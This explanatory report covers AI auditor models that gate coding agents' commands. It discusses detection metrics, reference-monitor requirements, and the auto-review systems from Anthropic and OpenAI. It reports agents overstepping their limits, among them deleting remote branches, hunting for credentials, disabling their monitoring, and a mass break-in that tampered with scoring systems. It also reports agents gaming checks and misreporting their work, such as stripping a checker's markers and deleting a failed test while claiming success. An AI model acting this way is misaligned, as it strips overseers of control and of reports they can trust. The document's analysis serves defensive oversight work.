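# Fixed auditor models for AI-written code, and whether they can oversee a more capable generator

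## What an auditor model does and how it is measured

An auditor model is an AI system that reads code or commands from another AI system, the generator, and decides whether they may run. In 2026 the generator is usually a coding agent, a language model that uses a computer to work through a task in many steps, writing files, running programs and correcting its errors. The auditor receives the proposed command or code change, usually some record of what the user asked for, and a rulebook (the written instructions and policy it has to apply). It returns a verdict, allow or block, often with a reason.

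Software teams have long checked code by running tests and reviewing each other's work. An auditor model does part of the reviewing. It can judge things that an ordinary program cannot, such as whether a deletion fits what the user wanted, but like a human reviewer, it is sometimes wrong.

### From request to execution

Suppose a programmer asks a generator to tidy up a project. The generator lists the files, finds leftovers from old builds, two unused modules and a dozen old branches (parallel copies of the code that people work on separately), and writes a short script to delete them all. Some of the branches exist only on the programmer's laptop. Others are on the team's shared server, and one of those holds a colleague's unfinished work.

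Tests are the first check on the script. A test is an ordinary program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. It is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same answer every time. The generator removes the two modules from a copy of the project and runs the tests, which pass. This is some evidence, though not proof, that the product works without the modules. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) points out that code can pass unit tests, which exercise small pieces separately, and still break the feature that the pieces belong to. Also, no test checks whether a colleague still needs a branch.

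The next safeguard is a sandbox, a closed environment in which a program can touch only certain files and usually has no network access. Inside it, the script can delete the build leftovers but can't damage anything elsewhere. But the script needs the network to delete branches on the shared server, so either the sandbox stops it or someone grants it access and loses the sandbox's protection for that step.

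The auditor compares the script with the user's request and with its rulebook, which forbids irreversible deletions that the user has not plainly asked for. It blocks the script because "tidy up" does not plainly cover a shared server, and it returns that reason to the generator. The generator can then submit a narrower script or ask the programmer. A very similar incident happened at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case in which a user asked for a clean-up of old branches and the agent deleted branches on the remote server.

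The last check is a person, who sees the command and clicks to approve it. This check becomes less reliable with use. Anthropic reports that people who see many approval prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of these prompts, though on its own this figure is weak evidence of inattention because most proposed actions should be approved.

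### Why a model does the reading

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and people cannot read it all. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. The number of changes merged into Anthropic's main code repository each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes each, 30,000 changes would take a person 5,000 hours to read.

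Code review by colleagues used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, as Osmani (2026) recalls in *Agentic Code Review*. An agent now produces a thousand lines in the time a person takes to read a paragraph, and people have responded by reading less carefully. When Anthropic released its own review product in March, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that many changes were being skimmed. A model can at least read every line of every change, but whether it understands the code well enough depends partly on when it reads it.

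### Two moments of review

An auditor can check a command before it runs or a code change before it merges into the team's shared version.

Review before execution can prevent immediate, irreversible harm. A command can wipe a shared disk or send a password to an outside address in under a second, and a later review can't undo the leak. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and another that attempted to alter the structure of a live database. But because the generator is waiting, the auditor has only seconds to decide, and it often judges a single action whose purpose becomes clear only several steps later.

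Review before a merge comes too late to prevent any of that, because the generator has usually already run the code, perhaps many times, while writing and testing it. The auditor can still protect everyone downstream from problems such as a bug that corrupts customers' records or a security hole that a stranger finds months later. It has more time, and it has more information because it can read the whole change alongside the surrounding code. Other checks also follow the review. On the Claude Code team, Wang writes, a change that has passed review goes first to the company's own staff, then gradually to the public, and engineers can withdraw it quickly if something breaks.

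Each of the two reviews can partly substitute for the other. Claude Code lets its agent edit files inside the project without consulting an auditor, because the project's history keeps the old version and a reviewer can look at the edits later. This rule is sensible for source code but would be a poor one for commands that reach outside the project, because they leave no old version to restore.

A company can estimate how many bugs a merge review would catch by running it on past code changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives such an estimate for claude.ai: an automated reviewer that read every change would have found about one in three of the bugs that had led to incidents there. Those bugs had already got past good engineers and the existing tests, so they were harder to catch than the average bug.

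### Four reasons why code may be bad

Anthropic's engineers distinguish four causes of a dangerous action. The distinction matters for measuring an auditor because each cause leaves different evidence, and an auditor that is good at finding one kind may be poor at finding another.

The most familiar problem is an honest mistake. The generator might write a loop that stops one item early, or treat a live, shared database as a test copy. An auditor with enough programming skill can find the faulty loop by reading the code. It can't identify the database error unless it knows which database the name refers to, because the same command is correct for a test copy and ruinous for the live one.

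Sometimes the generator understands the user's goal but takes a step towards it that the user never authorised. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent ran into a login error and began searching the machine's settings for other credentials. Code like this may contain no errors and be at fault only because the user's instructions, which are often vague, don't authorise it. Anthropic tested its auditor on 52 real actions of this kind, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the auditor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

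An outsider can also steer the generator by planting instructions in a web page or file, which the generator then follows as if they came from the user. This is called prompt injection. The resulting action tends to conflict with the user's request, which helps the auditor. For example, a programmer who asked for a tidy project did not ask for the contents of a password file to be sent to an unknown website. The same Anthropic auditor missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. This is only roughly comparable with the 17% miss rate, because artificial cases may be easier than real ones, and the 17% comes from a sample of 52, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A lower miss rate is still expected here, because the auditor can see a transfer to an unknown address in the command but can't see whether a user consented to an action. The auditor loses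 some of this advantage if it also reads the planted text, which may then steer both models.

The remaining cause is deliberate concealment, where the generator hides what it has done or pursues an aim of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) later examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found serious false reporting and evasion of oversight in a small share of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the conversion was complete. That looks more like cutting a corner than pursuing a lasting hidden aim, and an auditor that compared the report with the code could have noticed the missing test. A capable generator that set out to hide a fault would be harder to catch, because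 it would choose code that looks sound, and auditors can be misled.

A single score for an auditor is therefore an average over some mixture of causes. An auditor that scores very well on ordinary bugs may have had no practice with concealment, and its score will not show this.

### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Recall and the false-positive rate describe how well an auditor performs. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags. An auditor that flagged everything would have perfect recall but be useless, so neither rate means much without the other. An auditor's operating point is the pair of rates at which it is set to run.

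Two further quantities depend on the traffic. The base rate is the share of items that are harmful before anyone checks them. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

In an invented example, a generator proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful, so the base rate is 0.1%. The auditor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Blocked | Allowed to run | Total |
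|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound actions | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The auditor catches 8 harmful actions and lets 2 run. It also blocks about 100 sound ones. Of some 108 blocks, then, only 8 are right, which makes the precision about 7%. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When harm is rare, the denominator consists mostly of false positives. Raising recall to 100% would therefore lift precision only from 7% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would lift it to 44%. The base rate matters just as much. If the generator became more careful and proposed one harmful action in 10,000 instead of ten, the same auditor's precision would fall below 1%.

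Low precision is a practical problem because people start to ignore the warnings. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the code reviewer they built at OpenAI. They deliberately gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. They calculate a finding's expected value as the probability that it is right times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. By that formula, a block from the invented auditor is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents costs more than 13.5 checks and 12.5 false alarms combined. Losing a customer database is easily harmful enough to justify a block, unlike a misspelt comment.

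The effect of a false alarm also depends on when the review happens. Before a merge, a false alarm takes up a developer's attention. Before execution, it may only require the generator to try again, and the generator can often find a safer way to do the same thing. An auditor can therefore use a lower threshold for raising an alarm before execution.

The opposite error is to trust an "allow" too much, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. In the example, the share of harmful actions falls from 10 in 10,000 before the audit to about 2 in 10,000 among those that run. This fivefold reduction is worthwhile, but at a million actions a day it still leaves about 200 harmful ones.

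Recall is the hardest of these quantities to measure. Engineers can estimate the false-positive rate by counting how many actions the auditor blocks in ordinary traffic, since nearly all of that traffic is sound; Anthropic used 10,000 real actions. Measuring recall requires actions known to be harmful, and real ones are scarce, which is why Anthropic had only 52 overreaching actions. The test set also includes only harm that somebody noticed. If people and the auditor both miss the same fault, it is left out of the test, and the measured recall is too high.

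Counts from live systems do not fill the gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish figures on how well they oversee their agents. The company's own monitors blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This low rate limits how many false alarms there could have been, since each one is a block, but it does not show how many harmful decisions the monitors let through.

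Each of these rates applies to one auditor checking one generator, and generators change quickly. According to Anthropic, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening, based on tests of models before their release. A frozen auditor, by design, keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) it had when it went into service. Even if its recall was 80% at that point, it may no longer be an effective check on code from a generator two or three versions newer.

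## What "immutable" means and why it is wanted

People who call an auditor immutable, or unchangeable, may mean that its weights are frozen, that its rulebook stays the same, that the generator can neither alter it nor switch it off, or that its review is a fixed step between proposal and execution, so that nothing runs unreviewed. An auditor can have any one of these properties without the others.

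### Four properties that come apart

Freezing a model's weights is the easiest step, but the program around the model can still change a great deal. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code while the language models inside it stay frozen. The agent edited the code that decides what the models read and what happens to their answers, and its score on a standard set of programming tasks rose from 20% to 50%. One edit added a step in which another model compares several attempted solutions and picks the best. This judge was frozen, but the agent could rewrite the code around it in the next round.

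Fixing the rulebook is separate from fixing the model, because the same text can guide different models. A company might keep its rule against irreversible deletions unchanged for two years but replace the model four times in that period. Each model would interpret "irreversible" a little differently. Sometimes the weights stay the same and someone edits the text. Such edits can matter a lot. In one test in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), adding a single sentence raised the number of faulty programs that an auditor flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56.

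If an auditor runs on a separate server that only a security team can reach, the generator can't tamper with it, even if the team retrains it every week. Freezing the auditor's weights gives no protection if the generator can turn the auditor off. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the agents disabled their safety monitoring during routine tasks, and that one of them denied having done so. The reason is still unknown.

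The auditor's fixed place in the path depends mainly on the program that runs the commands, which must call the auditor every time and follow its verdict. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI already used automatic review in its products, but not in this test. It believes that its product safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe, but they could not block it because they were outside the path.

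One safeguard is to have a small program that the generator does not control decide whether work can proceed. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) proposes a method of developing software with AI in which the agent may ask to move to the next stage, but a separate program decides whether it has met the conditions. One version of the tool lost this separation, and the model began to report its own compliance. The developers withdrew that version. Moreira presents this as a single observation without a comparison, so it shows only that the failure can happen.

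### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a strict definition of a gatekeeper since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. A panel of experts studied the problem, assuming that one of those users might be hostile. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, where a cell might contain "read", "read and write" or nothing.

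Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- **Always invoked.** If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **Tamper-proof.** The companion volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), rules out certification if anyone can alter the mechanism, whether through a program or by hand.
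- **Small enough to analyse and test completely.** Without this, nobody can know that the mechanism works correctly in all cases, or even that the system always invokes it.

The study applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the operating system, even when the operating system was acting on a user's behalf. The check was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

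A language model can be always invoked if the program around it runs nothing without its verdict. In practice, products make exceptions. Claude Code's agent, for instance, may edit files inside a project without consulting the auditor. By Anderson's reasoning, the code that decides whether a file is inside the project is then part of the security apparatus, because a bug there would let edits outside the project skip review. Such bugs can also appear later. After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because several unrelated changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap.

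Tamper-proofing is harder to achieve in full. A company can prevent direct alteration of the auditor by keeping its weights on a machine that the generator can't reach. But an unaltered auditor can still be misled, because a language model reads both the rulebook and the generator's work as text, and its design doesn't guarantee that the work won't affect how it interprets the rulebook. A reference monitor avoids this problem because it only looks up an entry in a table, and the program requesting access can't influence the lookup.

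The size requirement is the one a large language model plainly fails. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, has more than 20,000 times as many weights as GCOS III had instructions. The weights are also harder to understand, because a single weight means nothing by itself, while an instruction has a documented effect that an analyst can trace.

Testing can't make up for this. There are about 10<sup>198</sup> possible commands of 100 characters, so any test covers only a tiny sample. If an auditor catches all of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks, its true miss rate on attacks of that kind could still be about 0.3%, and the result puts no limit on its miss rate for other kinds. Anderson made the same objection to "tiger teams", groups of experts whom an organisation asks to break into its own system, because a team's failure to get in doesn't show whether the system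 is secure.

A small deterministic program around the model is still useful. It could meet all three requirements, and it could guarantee that the auditor reads every command and that a "block" verdict stops the command. It could not guarantee that the verdict is right. That would require a judgement simple enough for a small program to make, as when a proof checker confirms a formal proof step by step.

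### Applying the definition to hard cases

A workable definition requires all four properties over a stated period: the auditor keeps the same weights and rulebook, stays out of the generator's reach, and reviews everything within its remit. Several common arrangements look immutable but meet only part of this definition.

| Arrangement | Frozen weights | Fixed rulebook | Tamper-proof | Fixed place in the path |
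|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that its vendor replaces | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen model with a rule file that the generator may edit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Frozen model whose input the generator prepares | Yes | Yes | Only the model | In name only |
| Auditor replaced every quarter | Between replacements | Between replacements | Depends on who replaces it | Yes |
| Auditor with the same weights as the generator | Until one of them changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

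Many companies rent their auditor from a vendor and reach it online by product name. If the vendor puts a new model behind that name, the customer may not notice, because its own rulebook and software stay the same. But the recall it measured was for the old model. Anderson described a similar problem in 1972, noting that when a manufacturer maintains the software, the buyer cannot certify that nobody has inserted a hidden way in. A vendor can reduce the problem by offering dated versions that it promises not to change, but the customer then has to rely on that promise. To check for itself, the customer has to hold the weights and compare their fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, with the one it recorded at testing. This limits the choice to models whose makers release the weights.

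The editable rule file is a more serious failure because the generator itself can cause the change. Keeping an auditor's rules in a text file next to the code lets the whole team improve them, but a generator with permission to edit the project can then edit them too. A generator asked to tidy up the documentation might shorten a rule that looks repetitive and accidentally remove an important exception. The simplest remedy is to have the auditor read the last version of the file that a person approved, rather than the version in the proposed change.

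An audit can be worthless even with a fixed model and rulebook if the generator prepares the auditor's input. For example, if the auditor reads only the generator's summary of a script, the generator can leave out a deletion by mistake. The auditor will then approve a summary that looks accurate, and the script itself will run unreviewed. The auditor therefore needs to receive the actual commands or files from a program that the generator can't alter. CrossAudit, the auditing system that Dong examines, does this by having the auditor read the exact files saved in the project's history.

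An auditor that is replaced every quarter still counts as fixed if the company tests each new version before use and the generator has no part in the replacement. The company then has a series of fixed auditors, each with its own measured recall and false-positive rate. The condition about the generator can be hard to meet at a laboratory where AI writes most of the code, because the generator may well write the training program for the next auditor or the tests that the next auditor has to pass.

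An auditor with the same weights as the generator can have all four properties, but it isn't independent. If the model makes a mistake when writing code, such as misremembering how a library function behaves, it may well repeat the mistake when checking. CrossAudit refuses to run if the project's settings name the same vendor for both roles. If the settings don't name the generator's vendor, the system records that it could not establish independence. In practice, sharing weights also conflicts with freezing them. When the generator improves, the company must either upgrade the auditor too, so that it is no longer frozen, or leave it alone, so that the two no longer match and a capability gap opens.

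### Reasons for keeping the auditor fixed

The most practical reason to keep an auditor unchanged is that the version in use is then the version somebody tested. Testing an auditor is slow, and any change to its weights or rulebook puts the results in doubt. Even an obvious improvement can have side effects. If a company adds a rule against touching shared databases, the auditor may start blocking harmless queries to them, and the company can't know whether it will without running the tests again.

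A fixed auditor also makes it easier to find out why something went wrong. After an agent has deleted a customer's data, an engineer will want to give the auditor the same command and see whether it makes the same decision. Frozen weights don't guarantee that it will, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. In Dong's tests on ordinary code, eight readings by the same auditor together caught nearly three times as many faulty programs as one reading. But the engineer can run a frozen auditor many times and measure how often it allows the command. If it does so in 9 runs out of 10, the engineer has found a consistent weakness, while 1 in 10 suggests bad luck. If the weights or the rulebook have changed since the incident, the engineer is testing a different auditor.

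To repeat an audit, the engineer needs a record of exactly what the auditor read, which CrossAudit provides as a receipt. The audit begins with deterministic checks, such as whether every file the code depends on exists. The system labels problems found this way "verified" because anyone can run the checks again. The language model then reads the same files, and the system labels its findings "raised" because they are opinions that nobody has yet reproduced. An ordinary program works out the verdict in a fixed order. A failed deterministic check blocks the change whatever the model concludes. A serious finding from the model alone either blocks the change or sends it to a person, depending on the project's settings.

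If the change passes, the receipt ties the verdict to the saved versions of the code and the rulebook, and to a fingerprint of all the findings. The system also logs every call to the model, with a fingerprint of the text that the model received. An outsider who doesn't trust the company can recompute the fingerprint of the findings and check that it matches the receipt. An edit to the rulebook between two audits will show up afterwards, but the receipt can't prevent the edit or show that the model's findings were correct. If the auditor is a hosted model, the log also doesn't establish which weights processed the text.

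The most important reason for oversight is that a system under review should not be able to improve its results by changing the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model that powered the agent, sometimes made up tool use, writing that it had run the tests and they had all passed when it had run nothing. The researchers gave the system the goal of fixing this. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's code added markers to the record, and a checking program looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate made-up tool use. The highest possible score was 2.

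Over 150 rounds, the system produced one agent that scored 1.67 legitimately. Its improvements included deleting claims of tool use from the output when no tool had run. Another agent reached a perfect score of 2 after two modifications. It had removed the markers the checker looked for from the record, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the model could still invent tool use without the checker detecting it.

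The checking program never changed. The researchers had hidden it from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they left it visible. Hiding it did not solve the problem, because the agent still controlled part of what the checker read. The result did not require any intent to deceive. The system chose high-scoring agents more often as the starting point for further versions, so any edit that raised the score tended to spread, whether or not it fixed the fault. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Their experiment implies that this part would have to include the record-keeping as well as the checker.

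A much larger case followed at OpenAI in July 2026, in the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Agents worked together to look for a general way to fool or tamper with the program that scored them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. About 700 agents took part in the break-in, and METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. They also studied ways to alter the records of their own work, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read those records. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents targeted both the checker and its input.

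According to OpenAI, other agents turned to its own systems on 19 July and gained administrator rights over part of its cloud service. OpenAI said the activity targeted the automated systems that evaluate models but ultimately did not affect the records those systems review (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, 2026). The agents were trying to do well on a test, whereas a generator at work is trying to finish a task. But an auditor can block that task just as a strict scorer can block a high score, and a sufficiently capable generator may find it easier to change the auditor's settings than the code it wrote.

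### What fixity costs

The obvious drawback is that a known fault remains until someone changes the auditor. If a frozen auditor wrongly allows a kind of harmful command that turns up once in every 100,000 actions, a system taking a million actions a day will run ten of them daily, or about 900 in a quarter. Because the fault remains, a generator that tries many versions of a command also needs to find it only once. And a fixed auditor can lose accuracy over time even if it had no serious fault when it went into service.

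A company could respond by allowing emergency changes, such as adding a deterministic rule that blocks the harmful command. Such a rule is quick to test and leaves the model unchanged. It works well when the command has a recognisable form, but less well for faults in the auditor's judgement, such as approving an action the user never authorised. The company then has to choose between an auditor with a known fault and a revised one whose faults it has not yet measured.

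Any procedure for changing the auditor creates another weakness in the people and accounts with permission to use it. A generator that can't alter the auditor directly might still do so with an engineer's stolen password. Insurance Journal reports that the agents in one of the 19 July incidents stole OpenAI credentials and used them to tamper with the company's cloud systems. Anderson expected permissions to change often, so the study proposed putting the programs that manage them inside the protected core of the system, under the same requirements as the monitor itself.

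For an auditor, the equivalent would be to protect the update procedure as strictly as the weights. Two people might have to approve each change, from accounts that no agent can use, after the new version has passed tests that the generator did not write. Even then, the generator may have written both the change and the explanation that the approvers read. If they approve it as readily as users of Claude Code approve its prompts, the generator will in practice influence how its own auditor works.

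## How auditors that check code before it runs work in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both added auditors to their coding agents in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's is auto mode in Claude Code, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced as a preview for business teams, and OpenAI's is Auto-review in Codex. Neither auditor reads every action, and the two differ in which actions they audit and what information they receive.

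### Claude Code's auto mode

Ordinary program rules sort each action first. Reading or searching files changes nothing, so it is allowed immediately. Most edits inside the project are also allowed immediately. Users can add their own rules to allow or forbid particular commands. The auditor checks the rest, mainly shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of further agents.

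Users' own permission rules could have let most commands bypass the auditor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode suspends these broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests.

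Rules that forbid a command always apply, so they are stronger than anything the user says in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the auditor will block attempts to send code to the shared server. But the auditor rereads the conversation at each check to find that instruction, and Claude Code shortens long conversations, so the instruction can disappear. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation as of late November, recommends a rule that forbids the command to anyone who needs a guarantee.

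The auditor's rulebook has a fixed part and a part that the customer can edit. The fixed part explains how to work out what a command really does and how to recognise consent. Whatever the generator chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. The editable part lists the servers and services that the customer trusts, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions.

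The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor answers yes or no in a single word, without reasoning. It is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the command runs. If it flags the action, it reads the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second verdict decides whether the command runs. Rereading the text takes little computation because the system can reuse its processing of everything except the final instruction.

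Anthropic measured both stages in March 2026:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so it can't lower the miss rate. By these figures, it clears about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct alarms about overreach. The 11% is based on five or six actions and could easily be off by a factor of two. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because a generator that was wrongly blocked on one action in twelve would be hard to work with.

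In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that the software company Gusto found at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions, and presents this as evidence that the auditor is useful. The auditor may be useful, but false alarms alone could account for Gusto's figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of containing a wrong block.

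### What the auditor reads

Claude Code shows its auditor the user's messages and the generator's commands. It removes the generator's prose, which could persuade the auditor to allow an action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes command output and the contents of files and web pages, where an outsider may have planted instructions.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the auditor also read the prose and the outputs, it did worse on the overreach cases, perhaps because a longer record gives the generator's framing more chance to influence the decision. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

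The chosen combination leaves the auditor without information it sometimes needs. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the generator cancels job 4127 on a shared computing cluster. The auditor can't tell whose job that is, because the list of jobs and their owners was in an output it never saw. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* by running nine models through one common auditing procedure. Even when the request stated whose jobs the generator was allowed to cancel, auditors missed 60% of the wrong cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. The experiment included no planted instructions in the auditor's input, so it measured the benefit of reading outputs but not the risk that they mislead the auditor.

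Anthropic has since let the auditor also read CLAUDE.md, a file in which users keep standing instructions for the generator. Before a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code itself runs a standard program that lists the unsaved changes, and it shows the result to the auditor. This output is safe to show because the generator neither chooses nor writes it.

A separate scanner also examines web pages, files and command outputs before the generator reads them, and adds a warning if something looks like a planted instruction. When the generator hands part of a job to a second agent, the auditor examines the assignment before that agent starts. Without this step, the second agent would treat the generator's instructions as the user's, and every action that followed from them would look authorised. The auditor also checks the second agent's actions as it works and reviews the whole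 job at the end. It can attach a warning to the agent's report at that point, but it doesn't withhold the report.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's generator, Codex, runs in a sandbox. In its usual setting, it can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, but has no network access. The auditor, a separate agent, doesn't review these actions. It reviews the generator's requests to go beyond the sandbox, for example to download a package or change a file elsewhere, and grants or refuses them. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature of that name gives the generator no new permissions and only changes who answers its requests. Elsewhere in its documentation, OpenAI notes that a person answers them unless the user turns Auto-review on.

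*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The auditor reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals, the generator found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

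The Codex auditor receives more information than the one in Claude Code. It reads the user's messages, the generator's progress updates, and the commands with their outputs, but not the generator's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out who owns job 4127, but this wider access also exposes it to the generator's arguments and to any text planted in the outputs.

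Other developers let the auditor gather information before it decides. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the auditor in the coding tool Cursor, a small model that can open files. They say it needs this ability because nobody can judge a command such as "run script.py" without knowing what the script contains. Claude Code's auditor can judge such a command only if the generator wrote the script during the session, because the script's text is then part of an earlier command. Cursor's auditor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations.

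OpenAI used requests that its staff had approved in March 2026 to estimate the burden Auto-review places on users. Auto-review approved 99.1% of those requests. The other 0.9% is at most a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, because people approve almost everything and some of Auto-review's refusals may have been right.

Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on artificial cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions to run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. This rate fell to 90.2% when the team added deletions and data tampering, though researchers often agreed with the auditor's assessment that the cases it let through were not serious.

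OpenAI's 90.3% isn't comparable with the 83% recall on overreach for Anthropic's auto mode. Anthropic used real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, while OpenAI generated its cases and did not publish how many there were.

Neither auditor helps a user who turns it off. In July 2026 several people reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. The deletions happened most often in full-access mode, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review running.

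### Auto mode compared with people who approve commands

Claude Code used to ask the user before most actions, so Anthropic needed to know whether an auditor would do better or worse than users. The August post puts users' approval rate at 97%, but that rate doesn't show what happens when a command is dangerous. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor.

The testers did coding work in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

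The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, so an inattentive person reviewing the commands the auditor allowed would have caught only those 6. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

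This is good evidence that routine approval by people under these conditions offers little protection. It is much weaker evidence about careful reviewers. The testers had none of their own code or customers at risk, and each saw just one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether a tester who caught it was reading every prompt or happened to read that one. A developer protecting a live database might do far better. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. The study also didn't count false alarms, so a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%.

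Users seem to pay more attention when a question is worth it. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a job, compared with 3% of individual commands. Users see a plan once, in plain language, and it covers something they have an opinion on.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

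The auditor may explain some of this gap, but users chose the mode themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who goes back to approving each command by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do that, manual sessions will contain more chances to cause serious harm, regardless of how well people review the commands.

### The revision after Apollo's tests

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, for a more hostile examination. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded, but withheld a second set.

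Anthropic responded mainly by giving the auditor more information about its environment. A command that sends code to a server is routine if the destination is the team's private project, but it leaks the code if the project is public, and the auditor did not always have that information. Claude Code now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs. Anthropic also wrote explicit rules on where secrets and confidential material may go.

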